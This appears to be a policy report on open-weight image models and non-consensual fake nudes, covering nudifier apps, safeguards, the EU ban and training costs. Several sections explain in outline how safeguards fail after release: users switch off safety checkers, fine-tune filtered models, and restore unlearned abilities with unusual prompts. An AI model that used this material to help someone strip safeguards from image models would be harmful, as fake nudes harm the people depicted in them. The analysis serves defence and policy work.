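Many people who make fake nudes use an app whose maker does not say which model it runs on. Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. Of these, 155 had a working function for putting any face on any body. The team tested each with four AI-generated faces and four nude bodies from an AI pornography website.

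All four swaps succeeded in 109 apps, and some succeeded in another 16. Only 30 blocked every swap. None of the apps advertised itself as a nudifier. The most popular, Reface, has over 100 million Android installations and blocked only some of the test pictures. On iPhones, 80 percent of the apps allowed every swap, compared with 59 percent on Android. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no specific rule.

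The test shows how easily someone could use these apps for abuse, but not how many people do. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count by Wired and Indicator of publicly reported fake-nude incidents in 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students, but it includes images made with every kind of tool.

The study describes the general techniques behind such apps without identifying the model in each one. Face swaps may often not need a recent image model, because the user supplies the nude body and the software only has to fit a face to it. Programs could do this with GANs before 2022, so face-swap apps could probably exist even if nobody had released an open diffusion model. But open release also contributed to these older tools, because volunteers had published face-swapping software such as DeepFaceLab on the code-sharing site GitHub.

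A nudifier has to invent the naked body, so it needs a model that can draw one and does not refuse. An open model is the obvious choice because its developer cannot cut off the app. Kamachee and colleagues describe dozens of nudifiers as the end of a supply chain that starts with open models, and the seven compliant editors on Hugging Face show that suitable models are easy to find. Many nudifiers therefore probably run on open weights, but neither study traced individual apps to their models, so nobody can give a reliable percentage.

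### Political fakes

None of these studies measured political disinformation, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that open image models have helped to spread it. The nearest thing to evidence is the Oxford list of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models. Of these, 46 depict people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films, 13 internet personalities and two mixed groups. None is devoted to a politician.

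That is weak evidence, because a general model may already draw a famous politician well enough without an adapter, and a propagandist may need only one convincing picture. Sexual fakes can have political effects too. The video that silenced a journalist for months also kept her reporting from her readers.

### Weights, filters and convenience

Kamachee and colleagues supply the material for a rough comparison of four cases, two of them hosted and two open.

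| Model | Access | Precautions against sexual images | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | hosted | filters on training data, prompts and pictures | no known large-scale NCII |
| Grok, winter 2025–26 | hosted | weak, and sexual video allowed on purpose | up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | open-weight | a filter that users could switch off | 37,075 sexual variants on Civitai |
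| Stable Diffusion 2.x | open-weight | adult material filtered out of the training data | 186 sexual variants on Civitai |

The developer's precautions seem to matter. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version, and anyone could download either. The company did not say whether it had filtered the training data for SDXL, which followed in July 2023. SDXL has 19,015 sexual variants on Civitai, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on adult material.

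The fall in sexual variants from 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.x to 186 for 2.x overstates the filter's effect. The 1.x models have about 0.49 sexual variants for every non-sexual one and the 2.x models about 0.20, which implies that non-sexual variants also fell, from roughly 75,000 to 930. People lost interest in the newer model for every purpose, partly because it also drew celebrities and imitated artists badly. Sexual variants still fell from about a third of the total to about a sixth, a much smaller drop.

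Many of the people who wanted sexual images could keep using the older, unfiltered version of Stable Diffusion. One Reddit user wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", meaning nudity or sex. The filter probably kept Stable Diffusion 2.x from causing much abuse, but it probably reduced the total by much less. If Stability AI had filtered the first version in the same way, people would have had no unfiltered version to go back to, at least until another developer published one.

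Developers of open video models have published little about such precautions. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports for the ten families and wrote to all the developers, and only one replied. They found some mention of filtering sexual material out of the training data for just two families, Wan and CogVideoX. No developer reported testing how its model behaved after fine-tuning on sexual images. Wan also dominates the sexual results, so either Alibaba's filtering was weak or users easily undid it.

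Convenience explains much of the abuse that the release of model weights does not. In 2022 abuse spread from celebrities to private individuals after volunteers had built easier tools around weights that were already public. Grok later produced sexual images at an enormous rate without any release of weights. Kamachee and colleagues say many of the people doing the harm are teenagers with little skill, for whom small obstacles can matter a great deal. They compare this with music and film piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the copies.

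If open image models had never existed, determined abusers would still have had Photoshop, face-swapping software and, for a few weeks, Grok. The pictures that depend most on open weights are probably realistic ones of a particular person in a new scene, made by someone whom a careful hosted service would refuse. The 15 million downloads of celebrity models suggest that there are a great many such pictures. Open models were probably decisive in the first years of digitally undressing people from a single photograph, but their share of the blame is harder to determine now that many apps offer this.

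Open models also keep adding to the harm for much longer. X changed Grok within weeks of the outcry. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the generation Stability AI trained on unfiltered web images, still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face at the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, more than two years after the model's release.

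## Whether safeguards can survive release

If developers could build lasting protections into open image models, a company could publish a useful model without also publishing a tool for making fake nudes, and supporters and opponents of open release would have much less to argue about. Nobody has yet built a safeguard that withstands a determined person with the weights, some skill and enough time, but some safeguards are far harder and slower to remove than others.

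### Filtering the training data

Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a list of over five billion captioned links to web images that the German non-profit LAION had compiled automatically. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 entries that he suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the list offline, checked it against child-protection organisations' records of known abuse images, and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

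The cleaning came too late for models that developers had already trained. It also dealt with only part of the problem, because an image model can combine things it learned from separate pictures. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. That is one reason to filter out all sexual material, a step that Kamachee and colleagues describe as a key defence.

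Stability AI filtered the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, removing those that a LAION classifier rated more than 10 percent likely to be unsafe. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for images under three words that people use to label nudity. They got 128 results for the 2.x models, at least 179,345 for the 1.x models and over 300,000 for SDXL, the 2023 successor. Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so the real gap is probably wider.

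Users disliked the change. One wrote on Reddit that version 2.0 was "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and another thought it would suit only an "overly sensitive prude". Stability AI relented within weeks. For version 2.1, released in December 2022, it continued training on pictures that scored up to 98 percent. SDXL later had 0.69 sexual variants on Civitai for every non-sexual one, a higher ratio than the 1.x models had.

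The filter explains only part of the difference. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which probably accounts for much of the models' trouble depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The 2.x models still attracted few sexual variants after the company loosened the filter, perhaps because people had already gone back to the older version.

A developer's claim to have filtered its training data can mean little. The technical report for Alibaba's Wan 2.1 has one sentence on filtering, which states that Alibaba scored all its training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate. Wan still became the most popular open model for sexual video on Civitai.

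An experiment with language models gives cleaner evidence because the researchers controlled how the models differed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to teach the models this material by fine-tuning them on such text, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training, and filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities. It also did not stop them from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

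Filtering training data may protect image models less than it protects language models. Dangerous biology consists of many separate facts, and a model that never read them has to learn them one by one. Nudity is much simpler to learn, particularly for a model that already draws people well. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning, and that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual images. Filtering still means that somebody has to collect examples and train the model before it can make them.

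### Removing concepts from the weights

Developers can also try to remove an ability after the main training. Researchers call this unlearning. One common method reuses the two guesses that a diffusion model makes when it generates a picture, one with a prompt and one without. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model, asks it for both guesses about the unwanted concept, and trains the released version to aim for

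target = (guess without the concept) − η × [(guess with the concept) − (guess without it)]

where η sets the strength. Ordinary guidance pushes a picture towards the prompt. Training on this target does the reverse, so a request for the concept produces a picture that moves away from it.

Unlearning changes a model's weights only slightly, and much of what the model knew probably remains in them. According to Kamachee and colleagues, unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning can partly restore the removed ability after most current unlearning methods. Black Forest Labs' suppression rate of 77 to 98 percent for FLUX.2 does not account for retraining. Even without retraining, suppression at that rate protects people better on a hosted service than in an open release, because the host can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

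Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. During training, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the unwanted material, measures how much of the ability to produce that material returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdalla and others in which diffusion models treated with a new unlearning method withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones.

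That result is promising for image models because the developer could keep the adapters that make open models useful. But 2,500 steps is only about 0.6 percent of the 431,000 that CompVis used to train the earliest Stable Diffusion, and each of CompVis' steps used a far larger batch of pictures. A hobbyist with a good graphics card could therefore easily do the training. The method would probably stop casual attempts, but one skilled person could spend longer and share the result.

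Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can also wear away a general-purpose model's safety training unintentionally, by fine-tuning it on harmless data. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. Tse and colleagues call for more cautious limits on open releases than on hosted ones, because developers who host their models can rely on controls that developers who release them openly give up.

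Some people think the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-funded people, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of compute and expertise. Image models that run on a gaming graphics card lack that protection.

To find out whether a safeguard will last, a developer has to fine-tune its own model on harmful examples before release. OpenAI did this with the open language models it published in 2025. None of the developers of the ten video model families reported running such a test, releasing a model in stages or using unlearning. Nvidia tested its Cosmos video models for sexual content and CSAM, but without fine-tuning them on such material.

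### Filters and licences

Users could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and researchers found ways past it even while it was running. It had some value for a school or company that wanted to use the model responsibly, but it hardly hindered anyone who wanted to make fake nudes.

Invisible watermarks and other labels are also harder to enforce after release. A hosted service can mark every picture on its own machines. Tse and colleagues write that users of an open model can run it without marking software and can remove even a mark built into the weights. People therefore can't tell from a missing mark whether a picture is real, although a mark can still identify pictures from people who don't change the software.

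Licences depend even more on the user's goodwill. Kamachee and colleagues call the terms of an open model "effectively unenforceable", because the developer cannot see who breaks them. Their figures on ten families of video models allow a rough check. The five whose licences prohibit NCII accounted for about 59 percent of the sexual search results on Reddit and 56 percent of the other results, so the prohibition made no visible difference. Stable Video Diffusion, whose licence has two sections against NCII, had the largest share of the sexual results.

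A licence can still help after a model has been misused, because it supports takedown requests and perhaps a lawsuit against a company that built a nudifier on the weights.

### Model-hosting platforms

Most people get their models and adapters from a few sites, which can refuse an upload, remove a file or ban an account. This gives those sites some of the control that the developer lost.

Civitai used this power in May 2025, when it banned models of real people. New regulations contributed to the ban, as did the payment companies, which could have cut off its income. The news site 404 Media, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in fake pornography.

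Users copied more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai before the ban. The two totals come from different dates, and users may well have saved the most popular models first, so the ban probably removed less than six-sevenths of the models people wanted. But anyone who wanted a model that wasn't on Hugging Face had to find a private copy or train a new adapter.

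Hugging Face was slow to apply its own rules to the re-uploaded models, some of which depicted celebrities who had been minors in the source material. According to reporting that Kamachee and colleagues cite, Hugging Face left some models online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, and others were still available after it had removed some. Tensor.art, a smaller site, actively moderates sexual content, which suggests that platforms can do more.

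Harmful models are hard to pick out for removal because the labels that abusers use also describe thousands of harmless models. Deleting by keyword would remove portrait-style models along with nudifiers.

Hugging Face could instead test what a model does by automatically running AI Forensics' test, a single plain request to undress an AI-generated person, on every popular Space before listing it. The test involves no real victim and takes a few seconds of computing. It would miss a model that complied only with differently worded requests, but it would catch those that comply with a plain one. It suits Spaces better than downloadable files, since Hugging Face can switch off a Space for everybody.

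### Whether partial obstacles reduce harm

Kamachee and colleagues argue that protecting other models is still worthwhile when one unfiltered model is always available, because many abusers will not take much trouble. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Their comparison with piracy partly supports them. People who could no longer find a pirated film in a search often paid for it, but someone who cannot find one nudifier may look for another.

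How much an obstacle helps therefore depends on two shares. Let d be the share of would-be abusers whom it stops from using a particular model, and s the share of those people who then succeed with a different tool. The share of abuse that it prevents is

d × (1 − s)

If an obstacle stops 80 percent of the people who would make fake nudes, it prevents 40 percent of the abuse when half of them find a substitute, but only 8 percent when nine in ten do. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of people find a substitute.

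Users' return to the first Stable Diffusion suggests that s was high in 2022. The jump in celebrity models after the release of Flux suggests that s was lower by then. Many people evidently preferred Flux to the old tools, so stronger protections in Flux could have prevented some of that increase.

Safeguards are most useful in a model that is clearly better than anything already available. Another model of average quality adds little danger with or without them. Older releases are therefore less of an excuse for leaving a better model unprotected, but several developers have to take precautions at about the same time. If one company filters its training data and a rival releases an equally good model without doing so, most abusers will use the rival's.

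Data filtering and platform moderation work much better together. After filtering, someone must train the model further before it can produce the excluded content. Once that person shares the resulting adapter, others need only download it, but moderation makes it hard to find.

### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, developers' safeguards have had to meet a legal standard in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced this standard by amending the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. The Grok scandal the previous winter had helped unite the European Parliament and the member states behind a ban.

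The amendment adds two practices to the list that the Act prohibits outright. One concerns AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The other concerns systems that make CSAM. In both cases, a company may not put a system on the market if

- making such material is its intended purpose, or
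- such material is a reasonably foreseeable and repeatable result, obtainable "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A nudifier fails the first test whatever safeguards it has, while general image models face the second. The law's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. As researchers improve tamper-resistant training, developers will have to do more to meet the same test.

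The article itself is stricter than this explanation because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Few lawyers would call FLUX.2's suppression reliable at the bottom of its range, where almost a quarter of the previously successful attempts still worked. But it greatly reduced the number of successful attempts, so the result could depend on which wording a court follows.

*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, advises developers to keep a written assessment of what their systems can foreseeably produce, evidence that they tested their safeguards, and a procedure for handling reports of misuse. The firm thinks a company relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. The same must be true of a company relying on a filter that users can switch off, since few people would call switching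 it off a significant technical modification.

Companies that break the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

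The law also removes an obstacle to testing. A developer that checks whether its model can make CSAM may commit a crime if the model produces any. The recitals allow such tests for assessing compliance where national law provides a defence, which would let a developer measure a safeguard it previously had to assume worked.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, supported the ban during negotiations. Writing for the group in *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that sexual deepfakes silence women and so limit their part in democracy, but they also wanted legislators to protect legitimate uses. The final ban does not cover cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, medical images, virtual try-on apps that reveal nothing intimate, or edits that do not make an existing picture more explicit. The text also requires a system intended for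 intimate pictures to have a way to collect and prove the subject's consent. A hosted service can do this at the point of use, but an open model running at home has no way to check consent.

Opponents think developers will block too much. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for a Swedish internet-freedom group, argues that no tool can determine whether someone has consented, so companies facing enormous fines will refuse legitimate requests. Alexandersson also warns that governments could later use the same controls against other content, and that people may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. The last objection is the strongest for open models, because a European authority can fine Black Forest Labs but has little power over an anonymous uploader on another continent.

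### Open weights and later modifiers

Publishing a system under an open-source licence does not protect its developer from the ban. The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under its prohibited practices or transparency rules, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The second exception matters for watermarks. Companies must make their systems add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated pictures, as far as technically feasible. William Fry says this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. An open developer can comply by publishing software that adds the mark, but its users can still remove it.

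It is less clear whether the weights alone count as an "AI system". Alexandersson doubts that the ban applies in the same way to someone who distributes only the weights of a general model as to someone who offers a finished tool. Weights cannot make a picture without other software. But Stability AI's 2022 release included that software, so it looks much more like a complete system. If the law excluded bare weights, a developer might avoid responsibility by leaving others to supply the software.

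The hardest question is whether fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, a developer that has filtered its data properly can publish the weights without being responsible for what others teach the model. Otherwise, the developer needs tamper resistance, which nobody has yet shown to last against a patient attacker. The answer could reasonably differ between somebody who trains an adapter and somebody who loads a finished one with a click. The recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss how a developer should correct misuse, which suggests that the law requires less corrective work after an open release, but they do not lower the standard for preventing misuse.

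The ban covers makers of adapters more clearly. Alexandersson argues that someone who fine-tunes Flux in order to undress people becomes the provider of a prohibited system, and that sharing the file in the EU is illegal. The purpose certainly fits the ban, but under the AI Act a provider must make the system available "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the system is free. Makers of celebrity models on Civitai had earned only about $1,500 in tips in total, so many hobbyists could argue that they were not engaged in commerce.

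Another part of the AI Act treats modifiers differently. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when these apply. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10²³ FLOP of training for models that generate text, speech, pictures or video. The first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which can each perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally used in training. The upper limit is therefore

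150,000 × 3,600 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Training rarely runs at a chip's full speed. At a third of full speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²², just under the threshold, so a larger image model could easily exceed it.

A developer that publishes a general-purpose model free of charge and discloses its weights, architecture and instructions for use is exempt from some of the duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, developers that make money from the model do not qualify, which probably excludes companies that charge for commercial licences. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model may take on the developer's duties, particularly after using more than a third of the original training compute. For the first Stable Diffusion, that would be 50,000 GPU-hours. The 15-minute adapter training advertised for Flux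 takes a quarter of a GPU-hour, so a rule based on compute will not reach the people who make adapters. The ban on nudifiers can reach them because it depends on purpose rather than compute.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the new ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. William Fry considers the recitals important for interpreting the safeguards test in the meantime, since the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025.

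### Platforms and private users in Europe

The ban also applies to people who use an AI system to make the prohibited material, but only if they do so on purpose. Alexandersson writes that someone who makes a fake nude on a home computer directly breaks the law. The law firm William Fry instead considers private conduct still largely a matter for national criminal law. The AI Act's exemption from its duties for users, which covers people engaged in "a purely personal non-professional activity", supports the firm's view.

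European criminal law will soon cover some of the gap. From 2027, a directive on violence against women will require every EU member state to criminalise creating or altering sexual images of a person and then making them accessible to the public (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it private would not commit that offence, though some countries' own laws may be stricter.

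Seck and Maier note that a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires every platform to remove illegal content once it knows about it, and also requires the very largest to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudifiers. That is a sensible place to start, because most people who make fake nudes probably use an app, and a store can remove an app for everyone. None of the four requests went to Hugging Face or Civitai, where the makers of such apps can find models to use.

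### Britain and the United States

British law covers private users more fully than the European ban does. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares the picture. The offence applies to a pupil using an open model at home, but the police can enforce it only if they learn that the picture exists.

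The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing, making or supplying an AI model optimised to create CSAM, with up to five years in prison. The word "optimised" separates an adapter trained for abuse from a general model that somebody could misuse, so the offence would pose a serious legal risk to people who upload such adapters but little risk to developers of ordinary open image models.

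The United States focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC can act against those that do not. Casper and colleagues had asked in 2022 for a legal way to get such images removed. The removal duty began almost four years after Stable Diffusion's public release.

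The American law covers pictures but not model files. A victim can require a platform to take down a fake nude, but she cannot use the same procedure to remove an adapter trained on her face, even though the adapter could produce a new fake the next day.

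## How much computing power open release puts in other hands

Open release could spread computing power in three senses. More people might be able to train an image model, more might be able to run one, or more might own the chips. Each can happen without the others. For instance, a company can train a leading image model without owning any chips.

### Training an image model

Training the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time in an Amazon data centre, according to the copy of the model card in Replicate's *Stable Diffusion*. Emad Mostaque put the market price at $600,000 (The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*), or $4 per chip-hour.

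Other figures for the same model are much lower. In *Import AI 328*, Jack Clark (2023) gives about $300,000 and also attributes the number to Mostaque. *Stretching Each Dollar*, a paper from Sony AI, describes a model that cost $1,890 to train, 118 times less than Stable Diffusion, which implies that Stable Diffusion cost about $223,000. The figures probably differ because of the hourly price used, since 150,000 hours cost $225,000 at $1.50 and $600,000 at $4. All of them seem to cover only the training run. The Decoder expected staff and data to cost more than the chips, and concluded that training costs need not give companies like OpenAI a dominant position.

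Mostaque, an outside competitor, guessed that DALL·E 2 had taken about a million A100 hours to train, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion. Even that run would have cost only $4 million at his price of $4 an hour.

Training soon became much cheaper. Clark reports that Mosaic, a start-up that specialised in efficient training, trained a model like Stable Diffusion for $160,000 a few months after the original, and then for under $50,000. The Sony AI model, which has 1.16 billion weights, cost $1,890 to train on only 37 million pictures. Some of those pictures were synthetic, however, and the researchers found them critical to the result. The $1,890 excludes the cost of training the model that generated them, so it understates the cost of starting from nothing.

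Academic experiments can be cheap too. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) compares ways of training an image generator on H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. The standard method took 1,520 chip-hours, and an improved one reached the same quality after about 904. At $2 per chip-hour, the standard run would cost about $3,000, and a university laboratory with two such chips could finish it in about a month. These models only draw objects from a fixed list of categories, so they wouldn't replace Stable Diffusion, but a student can use them to test a new idea.

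Alibaba's Z-Image, an open model from November 2025, is a better guide to the cost of a model that people want to use. *Z-Image* (2025) breaks its training into three stages:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First training, on small pictures of 256 by 256 pixels | 147,500 | $295,000 |
| Further training at many sizes, including picture editing | 142,500 | $285,000 |
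| Refinement and speeding up | 24,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | 314,000 | $628,000 |

The total is close to the price Mostaque gave for Stable Diffusion three years earlier, but by late 2025 that money bought far more computing. An H800 does roughly three times as many operations an hour as an A100, so Z-Image took the equivalent of about a million A100 hours. Mostaque's guess for DALL·E 2, which came from a much richer rival, was also about a million.

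Alibaba's team saved compute by keeping the model small, at 6 billion weights, and by training it to generate and edit images in the same run. It also removed near-duplicate images, which took eight chips about eight hours per billion images. The table leaves out the separate models that Alibaba trained to caption images and score their quality, and the large private collections of copyrighted images it used. A start-up could rent the same chips for $628,000 and still lack those images. This is one of the obstacles Widder and colleagues had in mind when they argued that publishing weights leaves the main resources in the same hands.

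The largest open image models probably cost much more to train than Z-Image. Alibaba's earlier Qwen-Image has 20 billion weights, FLUX.2 has 32 billion and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion. The Z-Image team writes that leading models often need "orders of magnitude more resources", though it had an interest in making its own model look cheap. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, reportedly cost about $10 million, or 16 times as much as Z-Image, which supports a difference of one order of magnitude rather than several. A medium-sized company with investors could pay $10 million, but a university department or a volunteer group could not.

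These costs came down mainly because chips got faster, rental prices fell and researchers published better methods. Free weights played a limited part. Some of the methods came from work on open models, but papers published without the weights would have passed on most of the same knowledge.

### The distance from the largest language models

The table below converts these training runs to FLOP. It assumes that the chips ran at their peak speed, about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for an A100 and 10¹⁵ for an H800. Chips run slower than this in real training, so the true totals for the three image models may be about a third of those in the table.

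| Training run or limit | FLOP | Multiple of Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experiment on 1,520 H800 hours | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Z-Image | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| EU's presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 60 |
| Level that most 2026 Claude models stayed under | 10²⁶ | 600 |

The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes him as adding that many "used considerably less", and says that the figure includes both the first and later stages of training. A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

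The compute gap between an image model and a leading language model is large but uncertain. If the chips that trained Stable Diffusion ran at a third of their peak speed, the 10²⁶ FLOP limit is about 1,800 times the compute they delivered. If a Claude model used a tenth of that limit, the ratio would be about 180.

Z-Image's training probably used enough compute for it to count as a general-purpose model under the EU's rules, which set that threshold at 10²³ FLOP, but it would have needed about nine times as much to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold meant for the most powerful models. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Anthropic has recommended the same threshold for regulating large developers'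 models since June 2026, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

We can estimate how far Stability AI itself was from that scale using an August 2022 post by Mostaque, which Willison quoted. Mostaque said that "every 36 hours" the company was using as much compute to train its next open models as Stable Diffusion had taken in total. Dividing 150,000 chip-hours by 36 hours gives about 4,200 A100s running continuously.

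Two other sources suggest that he was not exaggerating much. An article on Stability AI's site about its $101 million funding round reports more than 4,000 A100s in Amazon's cloud. *Faster, More Affordable AI Training in the Cloud*, a case study by WEKA, which sold data storage to Stability AI, describes about 400 Amazon machines of a type that holds eight A100s each, or about 3,200 in total. The lower figure may describe part of the cluster or a different date.

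Stability AI therefore had about 16 times as many chips as the 256 that had trained Stable Diffusion, but it would still have needed almost two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations at peak speed, and more than seven years at a third of that speed. It rented these chips from Amazon, which announced the deal in *Stability AI selects AWS as its preferred cloud provider* (2022) and said that models of this kind require thousands of chips and months of training. Amazon had a commercial interest in that claim because it rents out chips, and the first Stable Diffusion had taken far less. Stability AI also rented from Google and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, according to Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*.

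### Running a model at home

Open release has mainly spread the ability to run models. Someone who downloads an image model gets the result of hundreds of thousands of chip-hours of training without paying for them, and needs only enough hardware to run it.

Estimates of the graphics memory required for the first Stable Diffusion ranged from 5.1 gigabytes, in The Decoder, to 10 gigabytes, in the developers' instructions, a copy of which is on the Chinese code-sharing site GitLink. Later models are larger. At two bytes per weight, Qwen-Image takes 40 gigabytes, FLUX.2 takes 64 and HunyuanImage 3.0 takes 160, not counting the text encoder. Users can store the weights less precisely, which would reduce FLUX.2 to 16 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, but this may lower image quality.

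Developers have since moved back towards models that home computers can run. A fast version of Z-Image fits in under 16 gigabytes of memory and needs eight rounds of denoising instead of the 50 that CompVis used in its tests. Qwen Image 2.1 has about a third as many weights as the first Qwen-Image. Home users' access to good models depends on such decisions. If a developer publishes only an 80-billion-weight model, most people can't run it.

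Home computers could do much of the world's image generation. FLUX 3 Image Klein makes 400 pictures an hour on a gaming card. At that rate, the 4 billion pictures that people make with OpenAI's tools each week would take 10 million card-hours, or an hour a week on 10 million people's cards. Most people who want a picture, however, have a phone or an office laptop and don't want to install anything.

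### Running a model on rented chips

Many users of open models never run them at home. Nobody has published a reliable count of how the work divides between home and rented chips, but people have used rented chips from the start. Willison noted that in Stable Diffusion's first week, people could already try the model in a browser through Stability AI's own site, Hugging Face or Replicate, which runs models for a fee. Adapters also often come from rented machines, because people can train them on Civitai's site without a graphics card of their own.

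The large cloud companies also sell access to open models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database kept by a research group that tracks AI computing, notes that they host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that switches from OpenAI to a free model may still pay Microsoft or Amazon for the chips.

Renting computing power lets small companies serve a lot of people. Amazon's *Leonardo.Ai accelerates global growth* (2023) reports that, less than a year after the Australian start-up launched, its users were making 4.5 million images a day and had trained over 400,000 custom models on Amazon's machines. It is unclear how many of the images came from models with open weights.

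Such a service may need fairly few chips. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 for the model it tested. At that speed, 4.5 million images take about 2,200 chip-hours, or 91 A100s running for a full day. A real service would need more because users do not spread their requests evenly, but a start-up can rent a few hundred chips.

The same paper also compares two ways of getting a better picture out of an existing model. A user can generate 16 pictures and let another program choose the best, which takes about 29 seconds of chip time per prompt. Alternatively, a developer can improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for pictures that match the prompt. This takes about 2,000 chip-hours in advance, but afterwards a single picture is good enough. Each prompt then saves about 27 seconds, so the training pays for itself after

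2,000 × 3,600 ÷ 27 ≈ 267,000 prompts

A service that handles a million prompts a day reaches the break-even point in under seven hours. Someone at home who enters 100 prompts a week would need 51 years. A newer method that takes about 90 hours on faster chips lowers the break-even point to roughly 36,000 prompts, which would still take the home user about seven years.

Large services have an advantage because they can spread a fixed amount of compute over many users. Publishing the improved weights removes much of this advantage, because everyone who downloads them benefits from one laboratory's 2,000 hours of computing. Home users then need less compute, though they own no more of it.

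### Who owns the chips

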